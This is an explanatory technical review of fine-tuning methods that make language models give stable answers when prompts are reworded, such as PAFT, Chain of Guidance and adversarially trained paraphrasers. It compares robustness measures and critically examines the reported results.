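# Fine-tuning language models to withstand prompt rewording without full retraining: methods, cost and limits

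## What changes when a prompt is reworded, and how robustness is measured

Prompt sensitivity is the tendency of a large language model to give different answers to prompts that mean the same thing. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a prompt is the text it responds to. One item in COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, states that a man received a parking ticket and offers two possible causes: he parallel parked on the street, or the parking meter expired. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) gave this item in seven wordings to a fine-tuned version of Llama3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta. The model correctly chose the expired meter when told to select the most plausible cause, but chose the parallel parking when asked "What's the best option?" with a note that the answer should be a cause. It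 answered correctly for four of the seven wordings. Sadrieh chose this item from those on which the model's answers varied most, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

Researchers have proposed several ways to make a language model withstand rewording without full retraining. They train the model further on many wordings of the same prompt, reward it for giving consistent answers across them, adjust its internal values, or change only how people query it. Any claim that one of these methods works depends on what sort of rewording the test used and what it counted as a stable answer.

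### Paraphrases, format changes and typos

A change to a prompt preserves meaning if the right answer should stay the same. A paraphrase makes the same request in different words, as when "What caused this?" becomes "Why did this happen?". A format change keeps the words but alters their separators, spacing, casing or layout, such as changing "Answer:" to "ANSWER -". A typo misspells a word that a reader can still recognise.

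Papers tend to treat evidence about one kind of prompt change as evidence about all kinds. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) varied only formatting, yet papers on paraphrase regularly cite it as background. One of them is *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), whose benchmark rewords questions and leaves formatting alone. Generalizing this way does more harm when the evidence is about remedies. If a training method makes a model less sensitive to stray spaces, its effect on paraphrases is unknown until someone tests it.

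There is some evidence that the three act differently inside the model. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, made one, two or three small edits to a prompt: misspelling words, disturbing the spacing, casing or punctuation, or swapping words for equivalents. They then measured how far each kind of edit moved the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers that it computes at each layer. On a set of open-ended instructions, typos moved the hidden states of Qwen1.5-4B furthest, format changes came next, and paraphrases moved them least. Their explanation is that a typo breaks up the tokens of a word, whereas a paraphrase of this kind leaves most tokens in place. The distance matters because, to a first approximation,

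$$|\Delta \log p(y)| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log p(y)\rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h\rVert$$

Here $p(y)$ is the probability of the answer token $y$, $\Delta h$ is the movement of the hidden state, and the gradient term measures how strongly the probability reacts to such movement. The right-hand side is an upper bound, so a large movement can change the answer a lot but doesn't have to. Liu and Chu also tested no model above four billion parameters, and their paraphrases were mild, swapping at most three words. Rewriting the full sentence might well have a larger effect than a typo.

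Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, measured direction instead of distance. They had a model rewrite 12,000 instructions in five ways and recorded how each rewrite shifted the instruction's embedding, a vector that represents the whole text. The average cosine between the shifts from different types of rewrite was about 0.22, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The shifts from typos, which they combined with irregular spacing, were least similar to the rest, at about 0.12. A correction that cancels the shift from typos would therefore be unlikely to cancel the shift from paraphrases. The five rewrites do not match the three kinds exactly. Xie and colleagues' "format/style" rewrite recasts the instruction in, say, legal or academic language, which makes it a paraphrase, and two others (adding irrelevant background, and adding hedges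 such as "roughly") arguably alter the request.

Some studies of "prompt sensitivity" go well beyond rewording. In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) tried 61 prompts on models that read images as well as text and found accuracy deviations of up to 15%. Several prompts include threats of penalties for mistakes. Another tells the model to act as a careless student, and a model that does worse on that prompt is arguably following the instruction.

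Even a paraphrase needs to be checked for changes in meaning. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Claude 3 Opus wrote four variants of a prompt that instructs a model to grade answers, and the grades agreed poorly across the variants. The variants scored 0.93 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, but human annotators rated their equivalence at only 76 out of 100, so some of the disagreement may reflect differences in what the prompts asked for. Sadrieh reviewed a public collection of human-written templates (fixed wordings with slots for each example of a task) and removed those that no model could reasonably answer. One template asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" was asking for, and the reply counted as correct was "other location". Such templates lower every model's worst score and make models look more sensitive to rewording than they are.

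### Pretraining, fine-tuning and LoRA

Pretraining is the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a body of text that often contains trillions of tokens. It sets all the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output, and accounts for most of the cost of building a large model. Fine-tuning starts from those weights and continues training on a far smaller collection. Sadrieh's collection, for instance, held 417,238 examples.

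Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is fine-tuning on prompts paired with target answers. For a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the training procedure lowers the loss

$$L(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This loss is small when the model gives high probability to each token of the target, given the prompt and the tokens before it. The formula does not include other wordings of $x$, so a model can have a low loss on one wording and a high loss on its paraphrase. Ordinary SFT on the first wording does not penalize the high loss on the paraphrase.

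SFT concerns what the model learns from. It leaves open which weights move. Full fine-tuning updates all of them, which means that the hardware has to hold a gradient and usually some further bookkeeping for every weight in the model. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids most of this. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix $W$ that it touches and learns a correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

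If $W$ has $d$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is an $r \times n$ matrix. The rank $r$ is small, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. $B$ usually starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. The update is low-rank because it passes through the middle dimension $r$, which limits it to $r$ independent directions.

Llama-3.1-8B contains attention matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, and full fine-tuning adjusts all 16,777,216 entries of each one. LoRA at rank 16, the setting Sadrieh used for this model, trains $16 \times (4096 + 4096) = 131{,}072$ numbers per matrix, or about 0.8% as many. After training, an engineer can add the product of LoRA's two matrices to $W$, and the model runs as fast as before.

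"Without full retraining" allows full fine-tuning but excludes repeating pretraining, whether with different text, a different tokenizer or a different architecture. Sadrieh fully fine-tuned models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters and applied LoRA to two with 8 billion. Training on many templates took six to ten hours per run, on one GPU for the small models and four for the larger ones.

### How large the effect is

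The two figures that made the problem well known, from 2023 and 2024, are both extremes. Sclar and colleagues built a tool called FormatSpread, which starts from a grammar of plausible formats. Each field of a prompt has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. The grammar varies the separators, spaces, casing and list numbering but keeps the words fixed. The tool uses half of a fixed number of evaluations to look for the best format and half to look for the worst, favouring the formats that look most promising so far in each search. The spread is the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats it finds.

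The spread in accuracy across prompt formats reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B, a maximum that has become the most quoted number in the field. The median spread was 7.5 points, about a tenth of that, across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, several models and prompts with different numbers of worked examples. The median is not reassuring, because testing ten random formats per task can only understate the true range, and a fifth of the tasks had a spread of at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Even modest spreads can reverse comparisons between models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time.

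Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each query in a varied set, then corrected them by hand. GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's response with its own and estimated the probability that the model's was better. For Llama-2-70B-chat, this win rate averaged 54.86% with the best wording of each query and 9.38% with the worst, a difference of 45.48 points. These points measure win rate rather than accuracy, and no single template produced either average, because the best and worst wordings differ from query to query. Part of the difference may also be noise in the responses and the grading, since the highest and lowest of eleven noisy scores, one for the original and one for each paraphrase, will lie some way apart even if wording has no effect.

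Measurements from 2025 show that newer models are still sensitive to rewording, at least to changes in formatting. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried 30 different characters to separate the worked examples in a prompt and changed nothing else. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. GPT-4o scored between 32.97% with "?" and 78.59% with "@". Its mean across the characters was 69.30% with a standard deviation of 8.80, so "?" was more than four standard deviations below the mean, and most separators lowered the score far less than the 45-point range suggests.

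*SCORE* (2025) reports the accuracy of open models across ten prompts. On AGIEval, a collection of human exams, Llama-3.1 405B stayed between 74.7% and 77.9%, while Llama-3.1 8B ranged from 43.1% to 57.1%. Size alone does not explain the difference, because Mistral Large, with 123 billion parameters, ranged from 49.9% to 68.5% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Su and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 was no more stable than the 8-billion version, and was more sensitive on a commonsense test.

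Choi tested the effect of paraphrasing alone. He had two commercial models reword each of 31,610 multiple-choice questions, then ran the original and both rewordings through Llama-3.1-8B. A wording counted as correct only if the model chose the right option under all eight shuffled orders of the options. By that standard, the model got only one or two of the three wordings right on 10,274 questions, about a third of the total. The share was 24% for general knowledge and 39% for mathematics. The strict standard inflates the count somewhat, because a model that is sensitive to option order will sometimes fail on one wording and pass on another by luck.

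Evidence on the flagship models of 2026 is harder to interpret. *AlienBench* (2026) asked models to invent an extraterrestrial creature, using six wordings of the request, and scored the novelty of the results. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged between 3.80 and 6.57 depending on the wording, and GPT-6 Astra between 2.13 and 5.07. Each model gave only ten responses per wording, and one wording said that the creature had "evolved" on its planet, which may well steer the invention. These figures show that wording still affects the output of current models, but they don't measure correctness, because a creative request has no right answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) suggests, from experiments that reword the answer options, that some of the variation in benchmark scores may come from how the benchmarks score answers.

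*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tested four models on dilemmas such as whether to bring a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first. Another model reworded the dilemmas, and two automatic judges vetted the rewordings, which left 262 pairs. Rewording produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the subject, such as the dog, first. That is reassuring about the study's own conclusions, but an average rate can stay the same while many individual answers change in opposite directions.

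### Measures of robustness

Which measure a study uses decides whether it can see changes of that sort. Let $s_{j,l}$ be the score on question $j$ under template $l$, between 0 and 1, for $m$ questions and $k$ templates. The average score of one template is $a_l = \frac{1}{m}\sum_j s_{j,l}$. Two common measures use only these averages:

$$\text{template gap} = \max_l a_l - \min_l a_l \qquad\qquad \text{worst-template score} = \min_l a_l$$

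The template gap is the same quantity as FormatSpread's spread, but computed over any set of templates. The worst-template score is the performance a developer would get by using the worst template in the set for a whole task.

Local variance works in the other order. It first asks how much the score on a single question varies across templates, and only then averages over questions:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{l=1}^{k}(s_{j,l} - \bar{s}_j)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{local variance} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j$$

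where $\bar{s}_j$ is the question's mean score over the templates. If answers are simply right or wrong and a share $p$ of the templates gives the right one, then $v_j = p(1-p)$. This is zero when all templates agree and reaches its maximum, 0.25, when they split evenly. The parking-ticket item, right under four wordings of seven, has a variance of about 0.245.

The strictest measure gives credit for a question only if every wording leads to the right answer:

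$$\text{all-paraphrase accuracy} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\prod_{l=1}^{k}\mathbb{1}[s_{j,l} = 1]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a single wrong answer makes the product 0. Choi sorted his questions with a test of this type, which required correct answers for all 24 combinations of three wordings and eight option orders. The measure is easy to interpret but depends heavily on the number of wordings, so scores from studies that use different numbers of wordings are not comparable. If a model had an independent 95% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would answer all of them correctly with probability 0.86 for three wordings and 0.60 for ten.

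A small example shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose a model answers four questions using two templates. It gets only questions 1 and 2 right with template A, and only questions 3 and 4 right with template B.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template A | right | right | wrong | wrong | 50% |
| Template B | wrong | wrong | right | right | 50% |
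| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every answer switches between right and wrong when the template changes, so local variance is at its maximum of 0.25 and all-paraphrase accuracy is zero. The template gap is also zero because both templates score 50%, which makes the model look perfectly robust by that measure.

Sadrieh measured how much of this goes on in practice. For each question, take the difference between its best and its worst score across templates, and average these differences over the dataset. Call the result the local span. The template gap can never exceed it, because the maximum of the averages is at most the average of the maxima (and the reverse holds for the minima). The interaction fraction is the part of the local span that the template gap misses:

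$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\text{template gap}}{\text{local span}}$$

In the example above, the gap is 0 and the local span is 1, so $\rho = 1$. If one template were best on every question and another worst on every question, $\rho$ would be 0. Sadrieh found a mean $\rho$ of 54% over eleven datasets and four models, averaged across differently fine-tuned versions of each model. Template averages therefore hide more than half of the brittleness that shows up question by question. Cao and colleagues' 45.48 points and Sclar and colleagues' 76 points are not directly comparable, because the first is a local span and the second is a template gap.

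The fraction varies widely around the average. It exceeded 70% on ANLI (a test of whether one sentence follows from another) and on WiC (whether a word has the same sense in two sentences), but was only 15% on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test on which a few templates consistently did badly. It fell from 66% to 41% between the smaller and the larger Qwen model, but only from 57% to 53% between the two Llama models. Guessing also raises the fraction. A model that guessed at random under each template would show almost no template gap on a large dataset but a large local span, so its interaction fraction would be close to 1. Some of the high values on hard tests may come from guessing. The 54% figure can't be assumed to hold for much larger models without new measurements.

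The finding fits with Cao and colleagues' comparison of seven models. Three Llama models had the same worst paraphrase on 2% of queries, and all seven models did on almost none. There seems to be no set of bad wordings that a user could learn to avoid.

Local variance has its own defect, because a model that gets a question wrong under every template has zero variance on it, the same as a model that always gets it right. If the example included four more questions that the model fails under both templates, local variance would drop from 0.25 to 0.125. The model would look steadier, although its answers to the original four questions would still flip.

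Sadrieh's solution is to average only over solvable questions, those that the model gets right under at least one template:

$$\text{local variance on solvable examples} = \frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j \in J} v_j \qquad\qquad J = \{\,j : \max_l s_{j,l} \ge \theta\,\}$$

The threshold $\theta$ is 1 when answers are scored only as right or wrong. For generated text, Sadrieh scored the overlap with a reference answer and set the threshold at 0.375. In the enlarged example, excluding the four hopeless questions returns the figure to 0.25. The correction is smaller on real data. For the model whose answers changed in the parking ticket example, it raised the figure from 0.097 to 0.114, and a threshold of 1 would have raised it to 0.121.

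The restriction can mislead, because the set $J$ depends on the model under test. Another of Sadrieh's COPA items asks what happened after a couple got engaged. The first model gave the right answer under three of seven templates, so the item counted as solvable and added considerable variance. After training with a different method, the model gave the wrong answer under all seven, so the item left $J$ and the model's robustness score improved. Lucky guesses have the opposite effect and enlarge $J$. On a question with two options, a model that guesses independently under each of seven templates will be right at least once 99% of the time, so almost every such question counts as solvable. The measure is still useful despite these problems, but a fall in local variance is an improvement only if accuracy, and preferably all-paraphrase accuracy, has not fallen too.

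## The case for training on many wordings

Supervised fine-tuning usually puts every example of a task into one template, so the loss does not measure how well the model handles other wordings. The simplest remedy is to present the same questions in many wordings, leaving the answers and the loss unchanged.

On this view there is no need to reward agreement between answers, because a model that answers every wording correctly already agrees with itself. Suppose one question has $k$ wordings with losses $L_1, \dots, L_k$ and an average loss of $\bar{L}$. No loss is negative, so

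$$\max_i L_i \le \sum_{i=1}^{k} L_i = k\bar{L}$$

If the average loss over ten wordings is 0.01, no wording can have a loss above 0.1. A one-token answer then has a probability of at least $e^{-0.1}$, about 90%, under all ten. The guarantee weakens as the number of wordings grows. With 400 wordings, the same average allows a loss of 4 on one of them, which would give the right answer a probability below 2%. The bound also doesn't cover wordings outside the training set or questions the model never learns to answer, so experiments are needed to show how well training on many wordings works in those cases.

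### What fine-tuning on a single prompt does

In *PAFT*, Wei, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue that fine-tuning on one fixed prompt makes a model more brittle. They fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B with LoRA on reasoning and reading tasks and tested it under more than 450 prompts. Typically, fewer than a tenth of the prompts came close to the best accuracy, and some gave accuracy near chance. In one case, adding the word "Question" to a prompt raised accuracy over a whole dataset from 66.93% to 86.27%.

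These results show that a fine-tuned model is sensitive to wording, but not that fine-tuning made it so. In the preprint's main table, accuracy varied less across the test prompts after fine-tuning on a single prompt. The standard deviation for the untuned model was 8.38 points, averaged over five test sets. After fine-tuning, the average was between 3.51 and 4.78 points, depending on how Wei and colleagues chose the training prompt, and the standard deviation fell on every test set whichever way they chose it.

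The untuned model is an imperfect baseline, though. It averaged 45% on Winogrande, a test with two options per question, where guessing would give 50%, so it probably failed to produce a readable answer under some prompts. Fine-tuning on any prompt teaches a model the expected form of the answer, and this alone would shrink the spread, even if the model also became more sensitive to departures from its training prompt. An instruction-tuned model that already answers in the right form would be a better starting point for testing whether fine-tuning adds brittleness.

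The table better supports a weaker claim, that the choice of training prompt strongly affects accuracy on other prompts. On Winogrande, a model fine-tuned on a human-written prompt averaged 78.16% on unseen prompts. When Wei and colleagues instead used the prompt with the highest accuracy on the training set, the average was 66.77%, 11 points lower, even though choosing a prompt that way seems sensible. Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, studied the same problem in models that act in a text environment and named it "prompt overfitting".

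### Switching prompts during training

PAFT (prompt-agnostic fine-tuning) replaces the single training prompt with a large pool. Wei and colleagues built the pool by asking ten language models from several companies to write prompts for each task. They used two strategies and took 20 prompts from each. In one, the models saw examples written by people, which kept the prompts sensible. In the other, they saw no examples, which produced more variety but also some poor prompts. Wei and colleagues kept the poor prompts because real users write them too. They then split the pool at random, with eight training prompts for every test prompt.

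Training draws a prompt $p$ from the training pool, inserts the next question into it and takes an ordinary gradient step. After $K$ steps it draws another prompt, and so on to the end of the data. The weights carry over from one prompt to the next. In effect, the procedure minimises the usual loss $L$ averaged over prompts as well as examples:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{p \sim P}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\; L\big(p(x), y\big)$$

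Here $\theta$ stands for the weights being trained, $P$ for the training pool, $D$ for the dataset, and $p(x)$ for question $x$ inside prompt $p$. Each pass through the data presents each question under only one prompt. Training never compares the model's answers to two wordings of the same question, and each step takes about as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Wei and colleagues tested PAFT on LLaMA3-8B with LoRA at rank 8. The tasks were HellaSwag, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning), Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) and the middle-school and high-school parts of RACE, a reading comprehension exam. They compared PAFT with LoRA trained on a single prompt, which they chose in four different ways. Two of these used existing search methods. BATprompt searches for a prompt that withstands small changes to the text, and ZOPO searches for one that scores highly. All figures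 below are percentages or percentage points on the test prompts.

| Training | Mean accuracy, five test sets | Standard deviation across prompts | Winogrande accuracy | Winogrande standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.24 | 8.38 | 45.15 | 11.78 |
| LoRA, human-written prompt | 81.86 | 4.78 | 78.16 | 7.97 |
| LoRA, most accurate prompt | 80.25 | 3.63 | 66.77 | 3.94 |
| LoRA, BATprompt | 81.56 | 3.51 | 69.01 | 4.45 |
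| LoRA, ZOPO | 83.32 | 3.61 | 74.75 | 3.81 |
| PAFT | 87.57 | 1.57 | 82.09 | 0.81 |

PAFT had the highest accuracy and the smallest spread on every test set. Its accuracy lead over the best single-prompt model ranged from 1.37 points on HellaSwag to 5.81 on PIQA.

Some of the table's other numbers need more caution. Wei and colleagues report an average standard deviation of 1.57, but the values they give for the five test sets average only 1.22. They also report the share of test prompts above a high accuracy threshold, which was 94% for PAFT and at most 40% for the other models. One entry in that comparison can't be right, because the model trained on a human-written prompt averages 92.35% on HellaSwag but is listed as having no test prompts above 90%. The means and standard deviations are therefore better evidence than these shares.

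The "unseen" test prompts came from the same ten models and the same two strategies as the training prompts, so they are new strings in a familiar style. One of the HellaSwag test prompts printed in the preprint even repeats a training prompt. A hurried user's prompt might differ from the training pool much more than these test prompts do.

The same group published a revised version, *PAFT* (Wei, Ou and colleagues, 2025), at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, in November 2025. It extends the method to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own answers, and to mathematics and tool use. The group reports 7% higher accuracy on unseen prompts than standard methods, with similar training efficiency. The abstract doesn't specify whether this is a relative gain or a difference in percentage points. In the preprint, PAFT scores 5.7 points higher than the model trained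 on a human-written prompt, a relative gain of 7%, so the revised paper's figure may well be relative.

The published abstract also reports inference 3.2 times as fast and attributes this to reduced prompt sensitivity. The preprint gives the figure as 3.25, based on the hours the PAFT model and the untuned model took to complete the evaluation. LoRA doesn't reduce the computation per token, so the speedup most likely comes from shorter answers. A model that has learned to name an option and stop finishes sooner than one that keeps writing, but ordinary fine-tuning also teaches models to do this. The preprint reports that PAFT was faster than the other fine-tuned models too, but the threefold figure doesn't measure that difference.

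*Prompt Augmentation Scales up GRPO Training on Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) used varied prompts for another purpose, to keep reinforcement learning stable when a model's outputs lose their variety. After this training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, reached an average accuracy of 45.2% over five benchmarks. This result doesn't show whether the model's answers would hold up if the prompts were reworded.

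Researchers have also used prompt augmentation with LoRA for column-type annotation, which means labelling what each column of a table contains, such as postcodes or surnames. The task suits the method because an engineer can reword the instruction freely without changing the table.

### Consistent answers from a stronger model

PAFT varies the instructions around a question but not the question itself, which users also reword. Asked when the Earth is closest to the Sun, Llama 2 7B Chat correctly answered January, but it answered July when asked at what point the Earth is nearest to the Sun. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*. They trained small models on reworded questions with answers from GPT-4. After LoRA training on this data, the model answered January both times.

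Chain of Guidance produces the data, starting from a question with a known answer. GPT-4 rewrites the question in four ways: with synonyms, with different word forms, with a different sentence structure and with different conjunctions. It answers each rewrite and shortens each answer to one or two words. Then, for each wording, it picks the best answer from a list of the short answers, the known answer and a "don't know" option. The chosen answer becomes the training target for that wording.

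Raj and colleagues built two training sets this way. The small one used 90% of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The large one added 3,000 questions from three other collections. On each set they trained Llama 2 7B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct for five passes through the data, once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning (which they call SFT). They measured consistency as the average similarity between the answers to different wordings of the same question:

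$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} s(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, and $s$ is a separate classifier's score for whether answer $y_i$ entails answer $y_j$. In a check with three volunteers, this score had a correlation of 0.73 with human judgements of whether two answers agreed, compared with 0.26 for a simple measure of word overlap.

| Training | Llama 2, small set | Llama 3, small set | Llama 2, large set | Llama 3, large set |
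|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.218 | 0.216 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| LoRA | 0.232 | 0.236 | 0.244 | 0.236 |
| LoRA with Chain of Guidance | 0.265 | 0.270 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.388 | 0.501 | 0.345 | 0.333 |
| Full fine-tuning with Chain of Guidance | 0.421 | 0.531 | 0.374 | 0.365 |

Raj and colleagues describe their models as more than twice as consistent as the originals. By this measure, that is true only of Llama 3 with full fine-tuning on the small set. By another of their measures, which uses a paraphrase-detection classifier, consistency doubles for both models with full fine-tuning on the large set. LoRA never doubles consistency on either measure.

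Full fine-tuning also achieves most of its improvement without Chain of Guidance. Llama 3's score rose from 0.216 to 0.501 without it and to 0.531 with it. The procedure added about 0.03 in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. The exception is a gain of 0.069 for Llama 3 with LoRA on the large set. That number is suspect because all three consistency scores for plain LoRA on the large set match those on the small set to three decimals, which looks like a copying error.

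The gain of 0.03 is probably real because it appears for both models and both kinds of fine-tuning, but its cause is less clear. If the comparison models were trained only on the original questions, the models with Chain of Guidance were trained on up to five times as many examples in the same number of passes, so some of their advantage could come from longer training rather than from varied wording.

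The source of the training data mattered at least as much as the number of wordings. Raj and colleagues repeated the LoRA training of Llama 3 with data from weaker models. On the small set, consistency was 0.270 with data from GPT-4, 0.225 with data from Llama 3 itself and 0.202 with data from Llama 2, which is below the 0.216 measured before fine-tuning. With GPT-4 data but only two paraphrases per question instead of four, consistency was still 0.245. Chain of Guidance is therefore partly a form of distillation, which copies a stronger model's knowledge into a weaker one. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of GPT-4's better paraphrases from that of its better answers.

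Consistent answers are of little use if they are wrong, so Raj and colleagues had people label the answers of three versions of Llama 2 and counted how often two answers to the same question were both correct. The share was 32.6% for the original model, 32.5% after plain LoRA and 34.7% after LoRA with Chain of Guidance. This is the most relevant result in the study because plain fine-tuning didn't bring the same improvement, but the gain is small and comes from about 80 test questions.

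Raj and colleagues recommend LoRA for practical use despite its smaller gains, partly because full fine-tuning did more damage to the models' other abilities.

### Random and hard wordings

PAFT and Chain of Guidance take paraphrases as they come. A model may already answer most of them correctly, and such paraphrases teach it little. For a one-token answer to which the model gives probability $q$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that answer's logit (the raw score behind the probability) is

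$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = q - 1$$

A wording under which the right answer has a probability of 0.10 thus gives a push of 0.90, ninety times as strong as the push of 0.01 when the probability is 0.99. If the model fails on one wording in fifty, most training steps under random sampling go to the other forty-nine.

The alternative is to look for the wordings that do most harm. In the limit, this replaces the average over wordings with a maximum:

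$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\; \max_{x' \in R(x)} L(x', y)$$

Here $R(x)$ is the set of acceptable rewordings of question $x$. The change fixes the weakness in the guarantee at the start of this section, which allowed a low average over 400 wordings even if the model did very badly on one of them. However, training then concentrates on wordings that users may seldom type, which could make the model worse on ordinary ones.

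Choi's RoParQ partly does this by selecting questions instead of wordings. It keeps the roughly one-third of questions that Llama-3.1-8B got right in only some wordings. Choi then fine-tuned models on such questions, using target answers that include reasoning about the paraphrase before giving an option. Any gain could come from the variety of wordings or from the practice in reasoning.

Choi's measure of success, XParaCon, is based on the standard deviation of accuracy across the wordings of a question. Like local variance, it needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

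*Hallucination-R1* (2026) goes further and trains a second model, a paraphraser, to produce rewordings that make the target model fail. The paper then trains the target model on these rewordings with LoRA. Unlike filtering a fixed collection, training a paraphraser can yield wordings that the collection lacks.

The Llama models that Cao and colleagues compared seldom shared a worst paraphrase, so a wording that is hard for one model may be easy for another, even within the same family. Questions that RoParQ selected with Llama-3.1-8B may therefore be little better than a random sample for a different model. This favours a paraphraser that trains against the target model, because it searches for that model's own weaknesses.

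It is less certain that training on random paraphrases also protects against hard ones. Raj and colleagues tested Llama 3 on five versions of each TruthfulQA question that they call adversarial. Consistency was 0.375 before training and 0.371 after LoRA with Chain of Guidance on the small set, so training made practically no difference. However, this is a poor test of protection against hard paraphrases, because the adversarial versions were easier by this measure than ordinary paraphrases, on which the untrained model scored only 0.216.

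### Paraphrases that change the question

All of these methods assume that the original answer is still right after the rewording, but this can easily fail. For example, AmbigQA, one of the datasets that Raj and colleagues used, contains two similar questions about when *The Simpsons* first aired. One asks about its debut as a short on another programme (April 1987), and the other about its debut as a half-hour show (December 1989). A careless paraphraser could turn both into "When did *The Simpsons* first air?"

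The training data would then contain one prompt with two different targets. If a share $a$ of its copies has the 1987 answer and the rest have the 1989 answer, the average loss, treating each date as a single token, is

$$-a \log q_{1987} - (1-a)\log q_{1989}$$

The loss is lowest when the model gives the two answers probabilities of $a$ and $1-a$. With an even split, the model learns to give each answer a probability of one half, and training cannot bring the loss below $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If only one of the two questions loses its detail, there is no visible conflict, but the model learns to give a specific answer to a vaguer question. Over many such examples, it may learn to ignore details that should change its answer. A test with only meaning-preserving changes would not detect this, and might even give the model a higher score for it.

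Raj and colleagues give GPT-4 a worked example for each way of paraphrasing, and one example is faulty. It rewrites "Did you want to go to the store, but were you too busy?" as "Although you were busy, did you still want to go to the store?" The original asks whether the person was too busy, while the rewrite assumes the person was busy.

Their pipeline checks for duplicate questions and duplicate answers, which does not catch these errors. The way it assigns answers gives some protection, which copying the original answer to every paraphrase would not. GPT-4 chooses an answer for each wording separately, from a list that includes the answer it gave to that wording. If a paraphrase has changed the question's meaning, GPT-4 can choose an answer that fits the new question, and the training pair will be correct even though its answer differs from those for the other wordings.

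When only the template varies, as in PAFT, the question stays intact and the risk lies in the instructions around it. Wei and colleagues rely on human-written examples to keep half of their prompts close to the task. A clumsy prompt doesn't harm the data, because the target answer is still correct. But a prompt for a different task, like the Eiffel Tower template that Sadrieh removed, makes the target wrong for every question inserted into it. One such prompt in a pool of 400 would affect about one training step in 400. A person can read 400 prompts in an afternoon, while checking tens of thousands of individually reworded questions takes far longer.

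Selecting hard wordings makes the problem worse, because a change of meaning is a very effective way to make a model "fail". Suppose that a share $f$ of all paraphrases is faulty, and that the model misses the expected answer on a share $m$ of the faulty ones and a share $b$ of the sound ones. Among the paraphrases it misses, the faulty share is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)b}$$

If 5% of the paraphrases in a collection are faulty, and the model misses 90% of those and 20% of the sound ones, then 19% of the misses are faulty, almost four times the share in the full collection. If training lowers the miss rate on sound paraphrases to 5% and the misses are selected again, 49% of them are faulty. These rates are illustrative, but faulty paraphrases are overrepresented among the misses whenever the model misses them more often than sound ones, and their share grows as the model improves on the sound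 ones.

Besides the selection effect, training a paraphraser creates an incentive to change the question, because that is the easiest way to earn a reward that depends only on whether the target model fails. The reward therefore also has to require that the meaning stay the same, and an automatic judge has to check this. Such judges are unreliable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports high automatic similarity for prompts that human readers found only roughly equivalent. A paraphraser trained against such a judge for long enough is likely to find the changes of meaning that the judge misses.

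## The case for rewarding agreement between answers

Training on many wordings gives each of them the right answer as a target, but it never compares the model's answers to two wordings of the same question. A very low average loss does keep those answers close together, but on a hard task the average may never get low enough. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another. Its average loss is

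$$\frac{-\ln 0.9 - \ln 0.6}{2} \approx 0.308$$

A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.735 under both wordings has the same average loss, although its answer doesn't depend on the wording. Supporters of consistency training therefore add a consistency loss, a term that is larger for the first model than for the second. This term also lets a developer train on unlabelled questions, because comparing two answers doesn't require knowing which one is right.

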